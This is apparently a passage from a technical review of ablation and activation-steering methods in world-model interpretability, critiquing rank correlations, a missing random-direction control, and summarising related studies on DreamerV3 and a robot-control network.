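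Rank correlations also ignore the size of the effects. If every effect under mean ablation were a tenth of the effect under zero ablation, the correlation would still be 1. Li and Janson also found closer agreement on rank than on size in their GPT-2 experiments. A researcher can't learn from a ranking whether the gem changes the agent's choice by 7 or 96 percentage points.

Replacing a token with a random codebook entry differs from resample ablation, which takes the replacement from another frame. Suppose only 5 of the 512 entries ever appear in the corner that shows the score. Resampling would always insert one of those five, but a random entry would be one of them only about 1% of the time. Zero and random replacement may agree so closely because both usually insert something that never appeared at that position in training. Resample ablation might agree with them less.

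#### The missing random control

Zhang also shifted the transformer's hidden states along directions that a simple readout had linked to the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses these directions.

The paper doesn't report results for random directions, which might have given similar correlations. For small shifts in any direction that affects the output, the divergence between the old and new predictions typically grows with the square of the shift. Over evenly spaced shifts starting from zero, the correlation between a shift and its square is about 0.97. The high correlations therefore don't show that these directions are special.

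The size of the changes is more informative. At the largest reported shift, the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball directions did (0.033 compared with 0.002). But without a comparison to random directions of the same length, we don't know whether even 0.033 is unusually large. Yao and colleagues included random edits of matched size in their tests of DreamerV3, STORM and DIAMOND, but they also scored predictions rather than choices.

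### Experiments on actions

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that compares zero, mean and resample ablation on a world model's recurrent latent and measures the agent's actions. The nearest experiments each lack at least one of these elements:

| Study | What replaced the original value | Recurrent latent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Zero, mean, random codebook entry | No | Predicted tokens |
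| Yao and colleagues | Matched donors, fitted edits, random edits | In DreamerV3 | Predicted images |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Zero, followed by recomputation | Yes, but model-free | Puzzles solved |
| Mini and colleagues | Donors with the same or a different cheese location | No | Most likely action |

Disagreements like those in the gem example are therefore predicted from how the baselines work, but nobody has measured their size in a trained DreamerV3.

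*ALAM* (2026) compares three interventions on a robot-control network that generates latents alongside its actions. The network isn't a recurrent world model, and the interventions don't match zero, mean and resample ablation. One fixed the latents at their initial random noise, another stopped the actions from using them, and the third shuffled their order in time. Average success on 50 simulated tasks fell from 85.0% to 76.0%, 76.4% and 75.3%, respectively. The study uses these results only to check that the network relies on the latents, and draws no conclusion from the small differences between the interventions.

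Unlike the average, success on the hardest group of tasks rose under all three interventions, from 82% to between 88% and 90%. It fell by at least 15 points on the medium and hard groups. A version of the network without the latents succeeded in only 47.9% of tasks overall. The latents may therefore have helped the network learn skills that it could still use after the researchers disrupted those latents. If so, ablating them in a trained agent would underestimate how much they had contributed to its training.
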